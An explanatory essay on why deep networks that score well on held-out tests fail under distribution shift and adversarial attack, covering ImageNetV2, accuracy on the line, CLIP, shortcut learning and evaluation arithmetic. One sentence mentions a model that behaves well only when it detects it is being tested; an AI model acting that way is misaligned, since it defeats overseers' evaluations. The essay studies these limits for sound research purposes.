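# Fragility of deep networks under distribution shift and adversarial attack, and the case for examining their internals before deployment

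## What a test before deployment can and cannot show

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers chosen during training, and much less on rules written by a programmer. These networks recognise faces, translate text, flag malicious software and answer questions in chatbots. Before releasing one, developers usually run a held-out test, which counts how many examples the network gets right from the same source as the training data but not used in training. Networks often score well on this test and then fail in use, for two main reasons. The inputs can differ from the training data (distribution shift), or someone can deliberately alter an input so that the network gets it wrong (an adversarial attack). Some researchers conclude that developers should understand what goes on inside a network before they deploy it. Supporting that conclusion takes several steps,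 starting with what a held-out test measures.

### Layers, activations and training

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes the list through a series of layers ("deep" means that there are many). Each layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of weights, adds a list of offsets and applies a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

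a′ = g(Wa + b)

where a is the list coming in, W the weights, b the offsets, g the simple function and a′ the list going out. The numbers in a′ are the layer's activations. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activations are different for every input. The last layer's output gives the answer, for example one score for each of the ten digits.

A network's internal representation of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations the input produces there. Researchers often describe this pattern as a mixture of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as fur in a photograph or anger in a sentence. In a common model, each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The simplest tool for finding a property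 is a linear probe. A researcher records the activations a for inputs with and without the property, then fits a list of weights v and a threshold c so that v · a is above c when the property is present. If the probe works on new examples, the layer carries that information in an easily readable form, though later layers may not use it.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is, and the training procedure works through the examples in small batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to reduce the average loss. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls the average loss over the training examples the empirical risk. Developers minimise it as a stand-in for the risk, which is the average loss over the whole population the examples came from. A network can reduce the empirical risk by memorising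 its examples, so developers also test it on held-out examples, where memorised answers don't help. The held-out score is therefore a fair estimate of the risk for that population.

### Three different losses

Let P be the probability distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the data met in deployment. Let f(x) be the network's answer to input x, y the right answer, and ℓ the loss. Three quantities then matter:

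- **Expected loss in training conditions:** L(P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the average over pairs (x, y) from P.
- **Expected loss in deployment:** L(Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the same average over pairs from Q.
- **Expected worst-case loss:** L(P, S) = E[max ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]. The pairs again come from P, but for each one an opponent picks the most damaging change δ from a set S of allowed small changes.

A toy classifier can have different error rates on test data, under distribution shift and under attack. Suppose its input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the right answer is "high" above 0.5 and "low" otherwise, but training has left its cutoff at 0.52. If the test distribution P spreads inputs evenly over the ranges 0 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1, the classifier makes no errors, and no held-out test of any size drawn from P will reveal the misplaced cutoff. If a shifted distribution Q spreads inputs evenly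 from 0.5 to 0.6, the classifier gets 20% of them wrong. If an attacker can move any input from P by up to 0.1, those between 0.6 and 0.62 can be moved to between 0.5 and 0.52, where the classifier is wrong, giving an error rate of 2.5%.

The worst-case loss cannot be lower than L(P), because the allowed changes include leaving the input as it is. L(Q) can be higher or lower than either of them.

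Trained networks show much larger gaps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it got 99.2% of the held-out images right. When a simple one-step attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of its brightness range, accuracy fell to 6.4%. A stronger attack might have lowered it further, so 6.4% is only an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy under changes of that size.

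Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that random sampling cannot estimate a worst case. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the results will almost always look the same as those of a system that never fails. An attacker, however, can search for the failure instead of sampling at random.

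### How the data can change

A distribution over inputs and answers has parts that can change separately, and statisticians name the types of shift by which part moves.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and right answer stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. Under *label shift*, some answers become more or less common, but each answer still produces the same kind of input. A winter flu wave, for example, raises the share of patients who have flu without changing its symptoms. Under *concept shift*, the right answer for a given input changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system that picks the right word in one state will pick the wrong one in another.

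*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every animal previously called a cat being called a dog from tomorrow. The pictures would look the same as before, so nothing in them would reveal the change.

Old data can, however, be informative about new conditions if an assumption links P to Q. Under covariate shift, one can estimate L(Q) from examples of P by weighting each example's loss by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the input's probability in deployment to its probability in training. Estimating that ratio requires a sample of deployment inputs, but not their correct answers. The method fails where Q produces inputs that P never does, as with the toy classifier, because there are no examples to weight.

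Such shifts are easy to build in by accident. The textbook gives a firsthand account of a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, and a test on held-out samples would have shown the same accuracy because they had the same flaw. Deployment can also cause the shift. If a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default, and the lender acts on it, applicants will soon start wearing Oxfords to get approved, which is close to an attack on the model.

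### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong answer even though the right answer has not changed. A picture of a cat repainted to show a dog does not count, because "dog" is now the right answer.

Whether a model withstands attack depends on what the attacker may do, which is specified in a threat model. Carlini and colleagues give it three components: the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as having malware classified as harmless. For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capabilities by capping the change to each pixel, for instance at 4/255 of its range. Knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, where the attacker can at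 most send queries and read the replies. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

A small cap on pixel changes is a poor description of real attackers, who can also crop, rotate or repaint an image. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the cap because it makes robustness well defined, and because a model that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a broader one. Success under the narrow threat model is much weaker evidence of success under a broader one.

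### What zero failures establish

Suppose a network answers 10,000 held-out inputs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the inputs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, with n = 10,000. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, or 0.03%. At any higher rate, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 0.03% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on the harms of treatments, gives the rule with a warning that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is free of the suspected effect.

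Over a billion uses, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures. That is the upper bound at this level of confidence, and the true number could be zero. A billion uses is a realistic figure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets for language models (networks that produce text) typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure.

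In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a flawed model would pass a test without a single failure. Kaur writes about harmful output from language models, but the same arithmetic applies to any kind of failure.

| True failure rate | Clean result in 520 trials | In 10,000 trials | In 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
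| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The top row matters as much as the bottom one. A few hundred trials without a failure are good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, and Kaur objects to the view that such tests are close to worthless. But tests can easily miss rare failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has more than a one-in-three chance of passing a 10,000-item test, and would fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

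These calculations assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many items from one template. With 25 items per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction divides the effective number of trials by 3.4. As a rough approximation, 10,000 items are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 0.1%.

The bound also applies only to P. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking P and Q, a clean test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures might all lie in a region that the test almost never samples and deployment samples nearly all the time. More test items of the same kind lower the bound for P but still give no bound for Q.

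### The argument for looking inside

The case for examining a network's internals before deployment can now be set out in steps.

1. A held-out test measures loss under P only. This follows from how developers build the test and needs no experiment.
2. In use, inputs depart from P, by accident or by attack. This is an empirical claim, and how far and how often they depart varies with the application.
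3. The held-out score does not fix what the network does on those inputs. The toy classifier proves that it need not. Whether real networks with equal scores behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification, is an empirical matter.
4. So, where failures are costly, developers need other evidence before deployment. This follows from the first three steps plus a judgement about cost.
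5. Measurements of internal representations can supply some of that evidence. This is empirical, and the most disputed of the five.

Versions of this argument are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what networks compute), holds that a test score predicts behaviour in deployment only if the network reached it by the right mechanism, and that outputs alone cannot identify the mechanism. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls accurate prediction in new situations "arguably impossible" without an understanding of internals. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for reaching such understanding before models become overwhelmingly powerful, and compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI scan. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026)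 makes a more concrete suggestion, which is to find the internal components that keep working on out-of-distribution data and make the network rely on them. These sources mostly describe what interpretability could do, and are weak evidence that it does so.

The rival answer is to get the other evidence from more and better behavioural testing. Developers can collect data that resemble Q, write stress tests for particular behaviours, and attack the model themselves. A white-box attack uses the network's weights to find a bad input, but its result is still evidence about behaviour. Improving the tests can help far more than adding to them. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400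 clean results to lower the odds as much, if it had to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000.

Behavioural tests can estimate the risk of some failures that nobody has yet observed. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each test query, the probability that a language model would give a harmful reply, including queries where that probability was tiny. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also finds that estimates over many queries accurately approximate the risk on unseen ones, though rewording a single query can change its estimate. But neither result refutes the claim about new situations. Jones and colleagues assume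 that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their method accounts for the scale of deployment but not for distribution shift.

Critics of examining a network's internals doubt that the findings can predict its behaviour. *Position* (2026), which defends behavioural tests, grants that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but argues that these are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) agrees that behaviour alone is a limited guide to new inputs, but says that mechanistic work is laborious even for simple tasks and is not an evaluation by itself, because researchers who identify an algorithm inside a network must still work out where it fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, however, points out that a model's outputs in a behavioural test may give no sign of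 a problem if the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

*Position* recommends combining the two approaches, using behavioural tests to find a pattern and mechanistic work to explain how the network produces it. But developers would need more than an explanation after the fact to justify looking inside a network *before* deployment. An internal measurement would have to predict failures under Q or under attack that behavioural tests using similar resources miss, and it would have to do so on data not used to design it.

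## How accuracy changes when the data change

The held-out score is the easiest predictor to obtain of how a network will do on new data. Researchers have checked how well it predicts by testing the same networks on data from the training distribution and on data from a different one. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, because many trained networks can be compared on it.

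### A second ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to keep the distribution the same. They repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images, known as ImageNetV2. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to do much the same labelling task. Networks should have scored about the same on the old and new test sets, but accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

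To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference into three parts. Let T be the old test set, drawn from P, and T′ the new one, drawn from Q. Then

L(T) − L(T′) = [L(T) − L(P)] + [L(P) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L(T′)].

The last bracket is the chance error from sampling the new images, and with 10,000 of them it should rarely exceed one point. The first bracket is the effect of reusing the old test. Researchers had spent almost a decade choosing designs by their scores on the same images, and might have tuned their networks specifically to those images. If so, recent networks, which had been tuned the most, should have gained less over earlier ones on the new images than on the old. Instead, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the networks' ranking hardly changed. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between P and Q that the researchers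 who collected the new images had tried hard to avoid.

They found a likely source in the labelling. They had recorded each candidate image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
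|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing a detail of how the data were cleaned shifted accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst networks that came after AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the matching in the first row had gone wrong. Selection frequencies were estimated from about ten workers per image, so some doubtful images got high estimates by luck. They compare this to flipping each fair coin in a pile ten times and keeping those that always land heads, which look two-headed but are still fair. In their simplified model, with illustrative values and ten workers per image, the "matched" set behaves like a mixture of 71% ImageNet-quality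 images and 29% unfiltered ones. When they asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

So most of the drop came from images that were harder to recognise. This is still a distribution shift, and a worrying one, because nobody intended it and the labels were right. The images were also not much harder for careful people, who classified the two sets about equally well in an experiment cited by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

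### Corrupted images, new photographs and field data

Other researchers changed the data on purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet test images corrupted with noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, or heavy compression. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, counts 75 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks had become much more accurate between AlexNet and the later ResNet design, but that their relative robustness, roughly how much accuracy they lose when images are corrupted, had barely changed. The review also reports an objection that such tests give a network no chance to adapt to a corruption, whereas a camera with a dirty lens produces the same one in every picture.

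Pictures that people choose to post online share habits of framing and background, so Barbu and colleagues (2019) had people take new photographs for ObjectNet. The design also controlled the camera's viewpoint (*Spoken ObjectNet*, 2021). ObjectNet has 18,574 images in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, and its licence forbids training on them. The best recognition networks of the time did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ImageNet networks train on isolated objects, while an ObjectNet scene often contains several, so a network may name the wrong one. This may explain part of the drop. There were also doubts about some labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after a critic had allowed for them.

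*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practical uses of machine learning. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. In the first, networks train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018. In the second, they identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras in new places, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. In the third, Camelyon17, they determine whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph their slides.

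### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues asked how well the held-out score predicts the score after a shift. They trained networks of many designs and sizes on one distribution, tested each on held-out data and on shifted data, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The experiments covered more than 3,000 models. Theory offered little guidance, because the usual guarantee is

|acc_P(f) − acc_Q(f)| ≤ d(P, Q),

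where acc is the accuracy of network f on each distribution and d measures how different the distributions are. Unless d is small, the points could scatter almost anywhere.

When each model's accuracy on the new data was plotted against its accuracy on the original data, the points fell close to a straight line, a finding called accuracy on the line. The fit had an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for, where 1 is perfect) of 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on the satellite images. Much older methods, such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression, lay on the same line as deep networks. Training a network for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the line but not off it.

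The lines are straightest after a rescaling called the probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The transform replaces an accuracy by Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. Recht and colleagues suggest why a line might appear on this scale. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill s, and the network answers correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

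acc = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Solving for s on one test set and substituting into the formula for a second gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = u · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

This is a line with the same u and v for every network. A harder second test lowers the line, and the spread of difficulties sets its slope. The ImageNetV2 scores fit this model well. On the probit scale, AlexNet went from 0.16 to −0.15 and the best network from 0.95 to 0.59. Each lost about a third of a unit, although their accuracies on the original test were 26 percentage points apart. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

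Where such a line exists, the held-out score predicts how networks will rank after the shift and how far each will fall. But fitting the line requires labelled examples from Q and a collection of networks to test on them, so a developer facing a shift that nobody has measured doesn't know u or v.

The linear trend also fails for some shifts. On Camelyon17, networks that scored 95% at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each design did not remove this variation, though training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it. Adding random noise to small images also broke the trend. For the animal-camera images, R² was 0.881 among networks first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 among the others.

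Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy can even do worse out of distribution. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant input features can cause this, and shortcuts can too. A hospital choosing between tumour detectors might therefore find their held-out scores nearly useless, and an internal measurement that separated the good detectors from the bad would be valuable.

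### Accuracy above the line

If accuracies lie on a line, a network that does better on shifted data may just be better at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_Q(f) − β(acc_P(f)),

where β(x) is the accuracy on Q that the line gives for an ordinary network scoring x on P. They give the example of one network that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but the first loses much less. Since a method could raise ρ while making a network worse on both tests, they also report relative robustness, which is the plain change in accuracy on Q when developers apply the method.

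"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. Many of the networks had been trained specifically for robustness, but most of those training methods gave no benefit on natural shifts. Resistance to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

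Adversarial training is a partial exception that shows why they use two measures. On similar frames from the same video, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for networks of one standard design, adversarial training also lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary training.

Training on more data helped more consistently, but the gains were small. On natural shifts between datasets, the best of the high-accuracy networks trained on extra data were one or two points above the line, while one trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below it. On ImageNetV2, the largest gain cut the expected drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

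Test sets can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with a shift. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one particular network had misclassified. Networks less accurate than that one scored close to chance on it, but among more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. A low score on such a test partly reflects which network was used to select the photographs.

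### What CLIP changed

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which OpenAI released that year. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text, so that an image and its text got similar lists. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase whose list is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

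Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven natural shifts by up to 75%. Published figures allow a check on one of them. On plain percentages, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

ImageNetV2 accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2.

Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, so the line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on ImageNetV2. It scored 70.1%, 5.7 points more than predicted. The same calculation gives a very different result for a linear classifier that Radford and colleagues fitted to CLIP's activations using ImageNet's training images.

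| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2, predicted | ImageNetV2, actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.2% | 64.4% | 70.1% | +5.7 points |
| CLIP fitted to ImageNet | 85.4% | 74.6% | 75.9% | +1.3 points |

The second result is barely distinguishable from zero, since sampling error on 10,000 images is nearly one percentage point in either direction. It also extends the line slightly past 83%, where Recht and colleagues' data stopped.

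Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy by 9.2 points on held-out ImageNet images, and also raised it on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet. On less similar tests, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. A developer who checked only the held-out score would have missed these losses.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard networks on a wider set of tests and found that it generally failed to improve robustness except under natural shifts. Zero-shot CLIP also classified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels, a much simpler method. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like those digits. They conclude that CLIP does little about the underlying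 brittleness. The approach assumes that the training data are so varied that every input will count as in-distribution, which they call naive.

### Robustness or coverage

That admission led to a dispute about how far CLIP's scores on shifted data reflect robustness. Fang and colleagues, in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the loss function as explanations, which left the distribution of the training data. That distribution could help because varied data produce features that work on unfamiliar pictures, or because the data already contain pictures like those in the tests.

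Copies of test images in CLIP's training data explain little of its accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched that data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test sets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But a training image can be very similar to a test image without being a copy of it.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by retraining CLIP on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and measuring its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet's classes. A CLIP model classified 35% of sketches correctly when LAION had nothing close to them and up to 69% when it had duplicates, so similarity clearly mattered. They then deleted about 8.3 million of the 201 million training images, removing every one that was closer to a test sketch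 than anything in ImageNet is, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for networks trained on ImageNet predicts about 14%, so close matches accounted for about five of the 36 points by which CLIP had beaten it.

A year later, several of the same researchers found a gap in that argument. Deleting the closest matches had left at least 11 million other sketches, paintings and graphics in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to assemble a training set of 57 million images, almost all photographs. They cleaned the test sets the same way. CLIP trained on the photographs classified 17.8% of the renditions correctly. When they replaced 13 million of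 the photographs with renditions and trained again, that figure rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 39.7% to 39.0%.

Both results can be right, because training apparently has to include some renditions, but they need not be close to the ones in the test. The 2023 paper left open the possibility that CLIP recognises a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Adding photographs to the training set helped a little, by reducing the number of renditions CLIP needed to reach a given accuracy.

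The evidence suggests that models do well on renditions because their training data included renditions, rather than because they can handle new styles in general. This is less certain for today's much larger vision-language models. Leaving out renditions reduced accuracy by about the same amount with 4 million training images as with 57 million, and the researchers expect this to persist at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation. Renditions are still a distribution shift for networks trained only on ImageNet. In 2026 Khaitan and Banerjee found that three such networks separated classes much less clearly in their internal representations on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs.

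A test set is out of distribution only relative to particular training data. If a company does not publish what its model was trained on, outsiders cannot tell from a high score on ImageNet-R whether the model can handle new styles or was trained on many images in the styles being tested. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to classify sketches, but it is crucial for inputs that nobody anticipated, because training on the tested styles gives no protection there.

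### Averages and subgroups

A network can have high average accuracy and still fail on one kind of input. If that kind makes up 5% of a test and accuracy on it falls from 95% to 45%, overall accuracy drops by only 2.5 points. To reveal such failures, the WILDS satellite test reports accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world.

Before releasing CLIP, Radford and colleagues had it classify 10,000 photographs of faces, adding labels for animals and for criminals to the usual ones. CLIP gave an animal label to 4.9% of the faces overall, but the rate was about 14% for Black people and under 8% for every other group. It also gave a crime-related or animal label to 35.0% of the faces of children aged three to nine. Adding the label "child" reduced that figure to 4.3%.

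The fix for the children required no retraining and no knowledge of CLIP's internals. The researchers could find the problem because the photographs were labeled by race and age. A breakdown like this one will not include a group that nobody has thought to label.

### Two systems in use

Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google network that nurses in eleven Thai clinics used to check photographs of patients' retinas for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. About a fifth of the photographs failed the system's image-quality check, often because of poor lighting, so the system gave no diagnosis for them. Taori and colleagues mention the deployment of such a network as an example of how poorly laboratory accuracy can predict performance in practice.

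Refusing to grade a bad photograph is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it burdened the nurses and the patients who needed another appointment. An accuracy score calculated only on gradable images leaves these cases out. A trial in a few of the clinics would have exposed the problem, and better lighting would have reduced it, so this case is stronger evidence for realistic testing than for examining the network's internals.

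Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). Yet on November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into active work zones. One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere in the United States, its second freeway halt of the year. The company says the incidents caused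 no collisions or injuries.

The two findings are compatible. The 82% figure is an average over all 270 million miles the cars drove, and few of those miles were in freeway work zones, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a closed freeway lane. It also measures injuries, whereas the regulator acted on dangerous behaviour before anyone was hurt.

Press accounts of the order describe what the cars did but do not attribute it to a learned network. A driverless car also depends on maps, sensors and rules written by programmers, any of which could have caused a car to enter a closed lane. The freeway pause shows that a system with a good average record can fail repeatedly in one unusual setting, but it is not evidence that examining a network's internals would have caught the problem.

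## Why models with equal test scores behave differently in use

The tumour detectors tested on Camelyon17 could score equally well at familiar hospitals and very differently at a new one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that two different things can go wrong in such cases. In what they call a structural failure, the training data reward a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but not in conditions that matter in use, and the best-scoring network has to rely on it. In what they call underspecification, the data allow several rules that score equally well, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

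Retraining a network from different random weights helps to tell the two causes apart. If the data reward a shortcut, the new network should have the same defect. If the problem is underspecified, the new network will get the same held-out score but may fail on different inputs.

### A shortcut that beats a sound cue

Suppose a network chooses between two equally common labels, and each input contains two cues. In the training data, a shortcut points to the right label 95% of the time and a valid cue 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The shortcut alone is right in 9.5% of cases and the valid cue alone in 4.5%, so the cues disagree in 14%. To make the fewest errors, the network must follow the shortcut whenever they disagree, so the valid cue never changes its answer.

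| Rule | Accuracy in training conditions | Accuracy once the shortcut is unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the sound cue | 90% | 90% |

A held-out test wrongly ranks the shortcut above the intended rule. More data from the same source would only confirm that the shortcut scores better. If the correlation reversed, so that the shortcut was right 5% of the time, the accuracy of a network that relies on it would also fall to 5%.

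This becomes a case of underspecification if the sound cue, like the shortcut, is right 95% of the time in training. Each cue is then right in half of the cases where they disagree, so a network scores 95% however it settles those cases. One training run may return a network that follows the sound cue and scores 95% in use, while another returns a network that follows the shortcut and scores 50%. The developer could not tell the two networks apart by their held-out scores.

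### Surgical ink and hospital markers

Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a suspicious mole with ink. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, measured how this ink affects a melanoma-detecting network marketed in Europe as an approved medical device. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without violet surgical ink. Without ink, the network flagged 22 of the melanomas and 17 of the benign moles. With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas but also 58 benign moles, more than half of them.

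The same moles appeared in both sets of photographs, so the ink almost certainly caused the extra alarms. The reason the network associated ink with cancer is less certain, but Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was common in its training photographs of melanomas. Cropping the pictures to the mole cut the false alarms to three, fewer than in the photographs without ink, so other things around the mole had probably caused false alarms too.

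D'Amour and colleagues give reliance on doctors' ink markings as an example of structural failure. The markings may reflect information that isn't in the photograph, so a network that ignores them scores lower on the held-out test. The markings don't help in use, where the network is supposed to contribute to the diagnosis itself.

A network reading chest X-rays can use the hospital as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC, the usual measure for these networks, is the chance that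 a randomly chosen patient with the disease is ranked above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

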